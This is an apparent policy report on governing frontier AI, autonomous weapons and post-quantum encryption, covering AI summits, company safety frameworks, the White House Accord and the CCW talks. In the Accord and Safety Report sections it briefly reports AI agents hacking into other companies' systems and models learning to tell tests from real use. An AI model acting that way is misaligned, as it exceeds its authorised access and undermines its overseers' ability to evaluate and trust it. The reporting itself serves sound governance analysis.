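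The treaty's obligations are legally binding, unlike the UN Dialogue's outputs, but many are so flexible that a government could comply without changing much. Governments report on their own compliance, and national bodies oversee it. Unlike members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties cannot demand inspections in each other's countries.

Article 16 is meant to apply before harm occurs and Article 14 afterwards. The treaty's general wording should stay applicable longer than a list of named technologies would. Correcting a weakness in the text could take a long time, since an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

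## AI summits, safety institutes and company commitments

The companies that build frontier AI have already made promises about how they will build it, while the Council of Europe's treaty still needs ratifications. Many of these promises came from a series of international summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the most recent came from a White House lunch in September 2026. None are legally binding, but they name the most important firms, which no treaty yet does.

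### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and all 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) notes that the declaration balanced "enormous global opportunities" against possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

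The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. The summit's most concrete result was a promise by companies to publish safety frameworks before the next summit.

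France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that mentioned safety only briefly. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The summit did not produce the shared risk thresholds planned in Seoul.

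By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the main subject had become adoption. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The head of the American delegation said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the text was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Companies' new promises at the summit were to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. India's technology minister reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

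So the number of signatories grew as the commitments became less demanding. This is partly because the participants included countries without a frontier laboratory, which tended to put access first, as they did at the UN Dialogue. But the rivalry between the leading powers would probably have weakened the summit series anyway. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main players want incompatible things, and that "better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles" cannot fix this.

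### What the companies promised in Seoul

Before the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to test products internally and externally before release, protect them against hackers and insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks.

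The Seoul commitments went further and were international. Sixteen companies made them at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu, South Korea's Samsung and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, among them the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, which would work roughly as follows:

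1. The company names a severe risk, for example that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold at which that risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. It tests its models against the threshold, including before release.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers or better protection against theft.
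5. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company does not develop or deploy the model.

The last step is the strongest promise in the summit documents, because it could require a company to give up an entire product. But companies set and check their own thresholds, as the UN panel noted, so a firm that set them very high could keep every promise without ever withholding a product.

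The promise to publish is easier to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored those 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would accept or specified clearly what would make it pause development.

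These scores are not rates of compliance, because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text and a score for a document is weak evidence of whether engineers follow it. An earlier study by Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures about their behaviour against the 2023 White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe, but outsiders could not tell, which is itself a problem.

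At least one company has been publicly accused of a breach. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no body existed that could settle the dispute.

### The safety institutes and their new names

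Governments also needed their own staff who could test models. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and others followed. In November 2024 an international network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China.

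The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, and the second used models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. Anyone could download these models, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The purpose was mainly to improve testing methods, since small differences in how two institutes set up a test can give different results for the same model. That work is useful, especially because many states have no means of testing AI safety at all, as *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out. But the network cannot demand a model or stop a release, so it is not an inspection system.

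In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, even though it belonged to an international network of safety institutes. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

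Testing continued under the new names. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August the American government and the leading companies agreed on a wider voluntary framework for such reviews but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release it. With this access, American officials may know more about frontier models than they did in 2023, but other governments cannot see what standard the Americans apply, so they have little reason to rely on the results.

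### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' scientific review has lasted better than their declarations. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN, nominated advisers. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

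The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as dependence on a few AI providers. Wilkinson and colleagues use the same three groups. The report's 2026 edition records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those decisions are evidence that company frameworks can affect a release. The report also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, a problem that the UN panel later raised.

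Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, and the two bodies overlap. The Safety Report has a narrower subject and a longer record, while the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly. Both have trouble keeping up with developments in AI. The Safety Report published two short updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow. Like the UN panel, the report makes no policy recommendations, so its influence depends on summits whose hosts have become less interested in its subject.

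### The White House Accord

By September 2026, accidents had created pressure for new promises. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

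On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation at a state dinner for China's president the week before. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

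The Accord fits on one page and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether the controls worked, and have a board committee review the reports of internal and external auditors. They also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". The original text had no deadlines or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

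On 3 December the White House announced the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
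| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord | End of January 2027 |

There is still no date by which an auditor must finish. A company must also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The standards are internal, so a strict company could fail an audit that a lax one would pass. The promise about the board is only to "aim to" meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

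A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees all this. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes plans for a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

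The Accord includes an outside auditor, which companies never clearly promised in the Seoul commitments. But its four layers concern how a company supervises itself, and they do not repeat the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks remain too high. The Accord also has no foreign members, although controls that work could still protect people abroad, because people all over the world use these companies' models.

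### Whether voluntary promises last

The main argument for voluntary measures is that they reach the right firms quickly. The Seoul commitments came six months after Bletchley, and the Accord took about a week from conversation to signature. The Council of Europe's treaty opened for signature more than two years ago and still binds nobody. Voluntary texts can also include firms whose governments would refuse a treaty, which is how Chinese and American companies made the same promises in Seoul. And they can prepare the way for law. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for safety frameworks much like those promised in Seoul, and the Accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

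Supporters add that voluntary rules leave room to innovate, including in safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, made this point about the Accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). In the same article, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He said this race drives companies to make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences.

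Good evidence supports Pascal's concern about the race. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, partly because it thought that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. Both companies were open about the changes, and their reasoning is defensible. But the changes show that competition can weaken a company's promise to stop at the point when the promise would require it to do so.

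Companies' safety record is mixed. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. The next day, according to Basu, *The New York Times* revealed that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Public alarm may explain why OpenAI acted on safety concerns in one case and not the other. If so, companies will show restraint only after an accident has drawn public attention, and only while that attention lasts.

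Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl. They say states should therefore draft treaty texts in advance and give the safety institutes formal powers to respond. The hacking incidents of 2026 were a small test of this argument. They prompted action within weeks, but with no treaty text ready, the result was a one-page pledge. In the week before the Accord, the United States and China also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump then played down further cooperation, asking why he would want to do anything when America was leading.

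Voluntary measures seem to work for promises that cost companies little, such as publishing a document or hiring an auditor. There is much less reason to trust them when a company promises to hold back a valuable model, because keeping that promise is expensive.

### The five questions

| | Summit declarations | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, with less on safety after 2024 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Companies' internal controls and audits |
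| Membership | From 28 countries and the EU to nearly 90 signatories | 20 companies from several regions | Six American companies |
| Obligation | None in law | Voluntary: publish a framework, set thresholds, hold back a model beyond them | Voluntary: controls, auditors and a board committee |
| Checking | None | None, apart from outside researchers | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Timing | Before harm, as statements of intent | Before release, and in principle during development | Mostly before harm, though accidents prompted it |

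None of these measures covers quantum computing or nanotechnology. Their coverage of AI depends heavily on who has joined, and membership is good among American laboratories but patchy among Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, are not among the 20 Seoul companies. The Accord is a national measure, so it could not close a governance gap even if every signatory kept to it.

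The Accord could improve on all earlier measures in how companies are checked. That will depend on details that the companies and the White House had not settled by early December 2026, above all whether auditors may see unreleased models and whether anyone outside the company and the American government will read the auditors' findings.

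## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The UN panel and the Council of Europe treaty both leave out military AI. Since 2014, governments have discussed one part of it in Geneva: weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an international text on these weapons, but they did not agree on whether it would be binding.

### A convention made of protocols

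The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The main text is mostly procedure. The rules on weapons are in five protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it:

- Protocol I (1980): weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays
- Protocol II (1980, amended in 1996): landmines and booby traps
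- Protocol III (1980): incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV (1995): blinding lasers
- Protocol V (2003): unexploded and abandoned munitions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can in effect veto a proposal, and they have adopted no protocol since 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, can vote when consensus fails.

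Military powers are more willing to join talks that require consensus, because nobody can outvote them. Their participation matters because a ban that covers only countries without the weapon is of limited use. But a state that benefits from the lack of regulation has little reason to give way.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW has acted early once. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance, and in 1995 a Chinese company offered one for sale. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) campaigned for a ban, and in September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The CCW's members adopted a ban, Protocol IV, a month later, before any army had used such weapons widely.

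Protocol IV forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid developing or making them, and it provides for no inspections. It also permits lasers that blind people only as a side effect, for example when aimed at a gunsight. Still, there is no public evidence that any army has used blinding lasers on a large scale since the protocol was adopted.

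The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for banning a weapon before it spreads, but how far it applies to autonomous weapons is uncertain. Armies could do without blinding lasers, and the weapon had a single purpose that was easy to define in law. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function, often just software, that can be added to a drone or missile that people also operate manually, and the major powers expect a large advantage from it.

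There may still be time to act before autonomous weapons come into wide use. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

### From the first mandate to the 2026 report

The CCW's members put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Any member state can take part, and the group too decides by consensus. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

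The group's instructions then gradually became more specific. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so this wording let both camps continue the talks.

The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text. Support for basing a treaty on it grew. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on it.

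The last week of talks weakened the draft. On 3 September In den Bosch circulated a revision without one much-disputed paragraph, which Austria said had covered manufacturing among other things. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he cut it because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He left the matter for possible later negotiations. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further cuts.

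Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that on the final day, 4 September, diplomats still doubted that the group would agree, because of American and Russian opposition. The group adopted its report by consensus that day. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) made a similar criticism but judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

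### Human judgement and control

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this wording is broader than it looks. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, as a launcher is with its missile. The adopted text requires only that they operate together, so a distant sensor that sometimes feeds data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a new weapon's. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

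In den Bosch summarised the other elements when he presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, has him listing four:

- International humanitarian law, meaning the laws of war, applies to these weapons.
- Human judgement and control are required to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and the text specifies how people exercise them.
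- States should reduce risks at every stage of a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand its use and expected effects.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable.

The second element does not clearly require a person to approve each attack. It ties control to compliance with the law, so a commander could plausibly satisfy it by setting the type of target, the area and the time limit, without ever seeing the target. Russia also says that human control matters, but it wants each state to choose what form that control takes. The phrase "human control" therefore hides much of the disagreement between states.

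According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft, which preceded the September cuts, prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for weapons to be tested in realistic and varied conditions, and for their behaviour to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

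The ICRC wanted two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included this second rule. Without the two rules, the text mostly repeats existing law, which may be why states that oppose new law could accept it.

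### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. Two proposals were under discussion in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

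The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) covered. Russia blocked the agenda, and much of the later bargaining took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies confirm the main points. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The wording then changed as follows:

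| Date | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Later on Friday and overnight | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
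| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and it had told the preparatory meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

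Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia says, but it was written for human decisions and does not settle how much a commander must know before a machine attacks. If each state answers that question for itself, the likely result is the "myriad of national approaches" that Austria warned about.

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the draft is finished. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP the process should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states can regulate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General Guterres had hoped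 for a legally binding deal by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

The current mandate is weak because it does not commit states to a binding result, and because any one of them can still block the text, its legal form or both. Critics have made too much of its use of the word "elaborate". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The CCW's 2021 mandate used the same verb for "possible measures", so the move to "an instrument" is a small step forward.

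### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

The General Assembly, by contrast, can vote, and few states there have opposed action on autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/62 on the subject passed in December 2024 with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later, in resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to advance to negotiations. The United States and Israel joined Belarus, North Korea and Russia in voting against.

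These votes put pressure on the CCW but are not binding. They also overstate support for a treaty, since the October text called for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Those states could still make a treaty outside the CCW.

States dissatisfied with the CCW have twice negotiated a weapons ban outside it. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. No single state could veto either treaty. About 160 states now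 belong to the mine treaty and about 110 to the cluster munitions treaty.

The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine, both outside the cluster munitions ban, have used these weapons in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Some members have also left: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26.

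Supporters of this route reply that a ban can influence states that reject it. Open trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped for about two decades, even among states that had not joined the ban on them. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise discourage exports and investment. It could also contain stronger rules, such as the ban on targeting people, because the states negotiating it would not need Russian or American consent.

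A third route is a vote in the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified. China joined in 2020, which shows that a major power that stays out at the start can still join later.

The absence of the major powers would matter more for a treaty on autonomous weapons than it did for the landmine treaty. Many small armies used landmines, but only a few countries lead in military AI, and several of them would probably not join a treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks. However, armed drones are becoming cheaper, so such a treaty could bind many future buyers even if it did not bind the main developers.

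Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the Geneva talks. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive. If the pro-treaty states wait until 2028, the weapons may have spread too far for an early ban. Preparing an outside treaty alongside the Geneva talks seems better, since a credible alternative is probably their best way to win concessions there.

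### Military AI that a protocol would miss

Even a successful protocol would cover only part of military AI. The expert group's description applies to systems that attack without an operator's intervention, so it would probably leave out:

- software that recommends targets for a person to approve, even if that person has only seconds to check
- AI that analyses intelligence, plans operations or manages supplies
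- cyber operations and disinformation
- AI in nuclear warning and command systems, unless it is part of an autonomous weapon.

The most important omission may be systems that recommend targets. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions by habit exercises little judgement but still meets the formal test of human intervention. A state could also avoid the rules by adding a nominal approval step to an otherwise autonomous weapon.

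The ICRC warns that police and security forces might use autonomous weapons built to target people outside war. The CCW applies to armed conflict, so a protocol under it would not clearly cover that use, though human rights law would still limit it.

Other efforts to govern military AI are voluntary or at an early stage. The 2023 political declaration on military AI is not legally binding. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but did not put this into a treaty. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a forum the UN recently added for discussing military AI more broadly.

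### The five questions

The talks are narrow in scope but important, and their description of the weapons does not depend on a particular kind of AI. They do not cover quantum computing or nanotechnology as such. The CCW has a better membership than any likely outside treaty would because it includes the leading military powers, although Iran and North Korea are absent. Each member would still have to accept the new protocol separately before being bound by it.

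The talks have so far created no new legal obligations. If they produce a protocol, states would have to apply it to their armed forces, and it would affect companies mainly through national law and military contracts. Existing law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, including autonomous ones, but leaves open how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons.

There are no plans for inspections comparable to those for chemical weapons, and compliance would be hard to check. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's command, and a state could change the software after an inspection. Tests, records of attacks and national legal reviews could provide some evidence, but mostly to the state that owns the weapon.

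The aim of the talks is to act before autonomous weapons spread, and the timetable is the main threat to that aim. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The blinding laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force after it was adopted. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it moved at the same pace, it would take effect for its first members in the second half of 2031.

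## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

A country can protect its data from the main danger of quantum computing by replacing the encryption that a quantum computer could break, and it gains from doing so whatever its rivals do. In that respect the danger is easier to deal with than autonomous weapons, where the talks depend on rival states agreeing to limit something they want. Replacement encryption already exists and runs on ordinary computers, but installing it in almost every connected device takes years and a great deal of money, and no international measure requires anyone to do it.

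### Why Shor's algorithm breaks public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the two main methods, multiplies two large prime numbers, which are very hard to find from their product. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different hard problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, as the French quantum computing company Alice & Bob recounts in *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026).

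Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern, a step that mathematicians call order finding (*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets it out in full). With the number 21 it goes like this:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 21, such as 2.
2. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing each by 21. This gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 6.
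3. Raise 2 to half the period: 2³ = 8.
4. Take the numbers on either side of 8, which are 7 and 9, and find the largest factor that each shares with 21. The answers are 7 and 3, the two primes.

Some starting numbers fail at the third or fourth step, and another must be tried. Only the second step is hard. RSA-2048, a common version, uses numbers of about 617 digits, which makes the period far too long for any ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold a combination of a vast number of powers at once. Reading it out directly would give only one of them at random, so Shor's method first makes the possibilities interfere, as waves do, until the likely results are ones that reveal the period, and an ordinary computer does the remaining work.

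Post-quantum cryptography uses problems in which nobody has found a pattern of this kind. The most widely used replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these replacements amounts to solving a large set of equations that each contain a small random error. A method taught in school could solve the equations if they had no errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with the errors on any type of computer. Nobody has proved that no such method exists.

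Some of today's encryption does not need replacing. Once two computers have agreed on a key, they encrypt the data with a faster cipher, such as AES. The best known quantum attack on the 128-bit version of AES would need about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). The vulnerable parts are the key exchange and the digital signatures that prove who sent a message or wrote a software update.

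Replacing key exchange is more urgent than replacing signatures. An eavesdropper who records a connection's key exchange and encrypted data today could later use a quantum computer to recover the key and read the data. Better encryption introduced later will not protect the recorded copy. Nobody can forge a signature this way until such a computer exists, so signatures can usually wait a little longer, except in devices that their makers cannot update.

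### How large a machine it would take

The latest published estimate, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), is that 22,593 qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits built so that one of the two main types of error is rare, which leaves fewer errors to correct. Alice & Bob develops them and has an interest in showing that they are efficient. Still, the figure continues a trend:

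| Published | Type of machine | Qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Superconducting, similar assumptions | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026 | Superconducting, with many more links between qubits | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces most of this history. The rows are not strictly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that designs with fewer qubits often demand more of the hardware, so a small machine could be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The drop between 2019 and 2025 is probably the most informative because it came from better methods, not more optimistic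 assumptions about the hardware.

Quantum computers may be able to break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that, with individual atoms as qubits, the faster designs need roughly 19,000 to 26,000 qubits to break a common elliptic curve and 67,000 to 102,000 to break RSA-2048.

None of these machines has been built. But a government that concluded from the 2019 figure that it had decades to spare should have changed its mind by now.

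### Mosca's inequality

How much this matters today depends on how long the data must stay secret. Murphy (2026), in *International Inequality and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a UN University brief published in June, explains a simple test named after the mathematician Michele Mosca. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration to new encryption will take, and Z is the number of years until a machine can break the old encryption.

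Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. The last records encrypted the old way need protection until year 18, which is 3 years after the computer arrives. Anyone who copied records encrypted between year 5 and year 8 could read them before their 10 years of secrecy end. If the hospital could finish migrating in 5 years, no records would be exposed.

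If a quantum computer able to break the encryption arrived as early as year 9, it would expose every record encrypted between a year ago and the end of the migration. Once X alone is greater than Z, a faster migration can reduce the damage but not prevent it.

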